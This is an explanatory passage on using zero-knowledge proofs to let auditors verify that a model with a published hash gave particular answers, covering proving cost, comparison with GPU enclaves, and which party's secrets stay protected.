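A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It is a mathematical proof that someone did a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret inputs. A developer could publish the hash of its model, run the auditor's questions and supply a proof that the model with that hash gave those answers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation.

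Producing the proof is the slow part. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, which was about 100 times slower than a GPU. Researchers have produced proofs for selected neural networks, but Bicakci thinks they require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. GPU enclaves can already run models of that size.

Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only one side's secrets in this arrangement. Whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions. If the developer produces it, the auditor never sees the weights, but the developer sees every question. An auditor could use this method for questions that are already public, or for a final test whose questions won't be reused.
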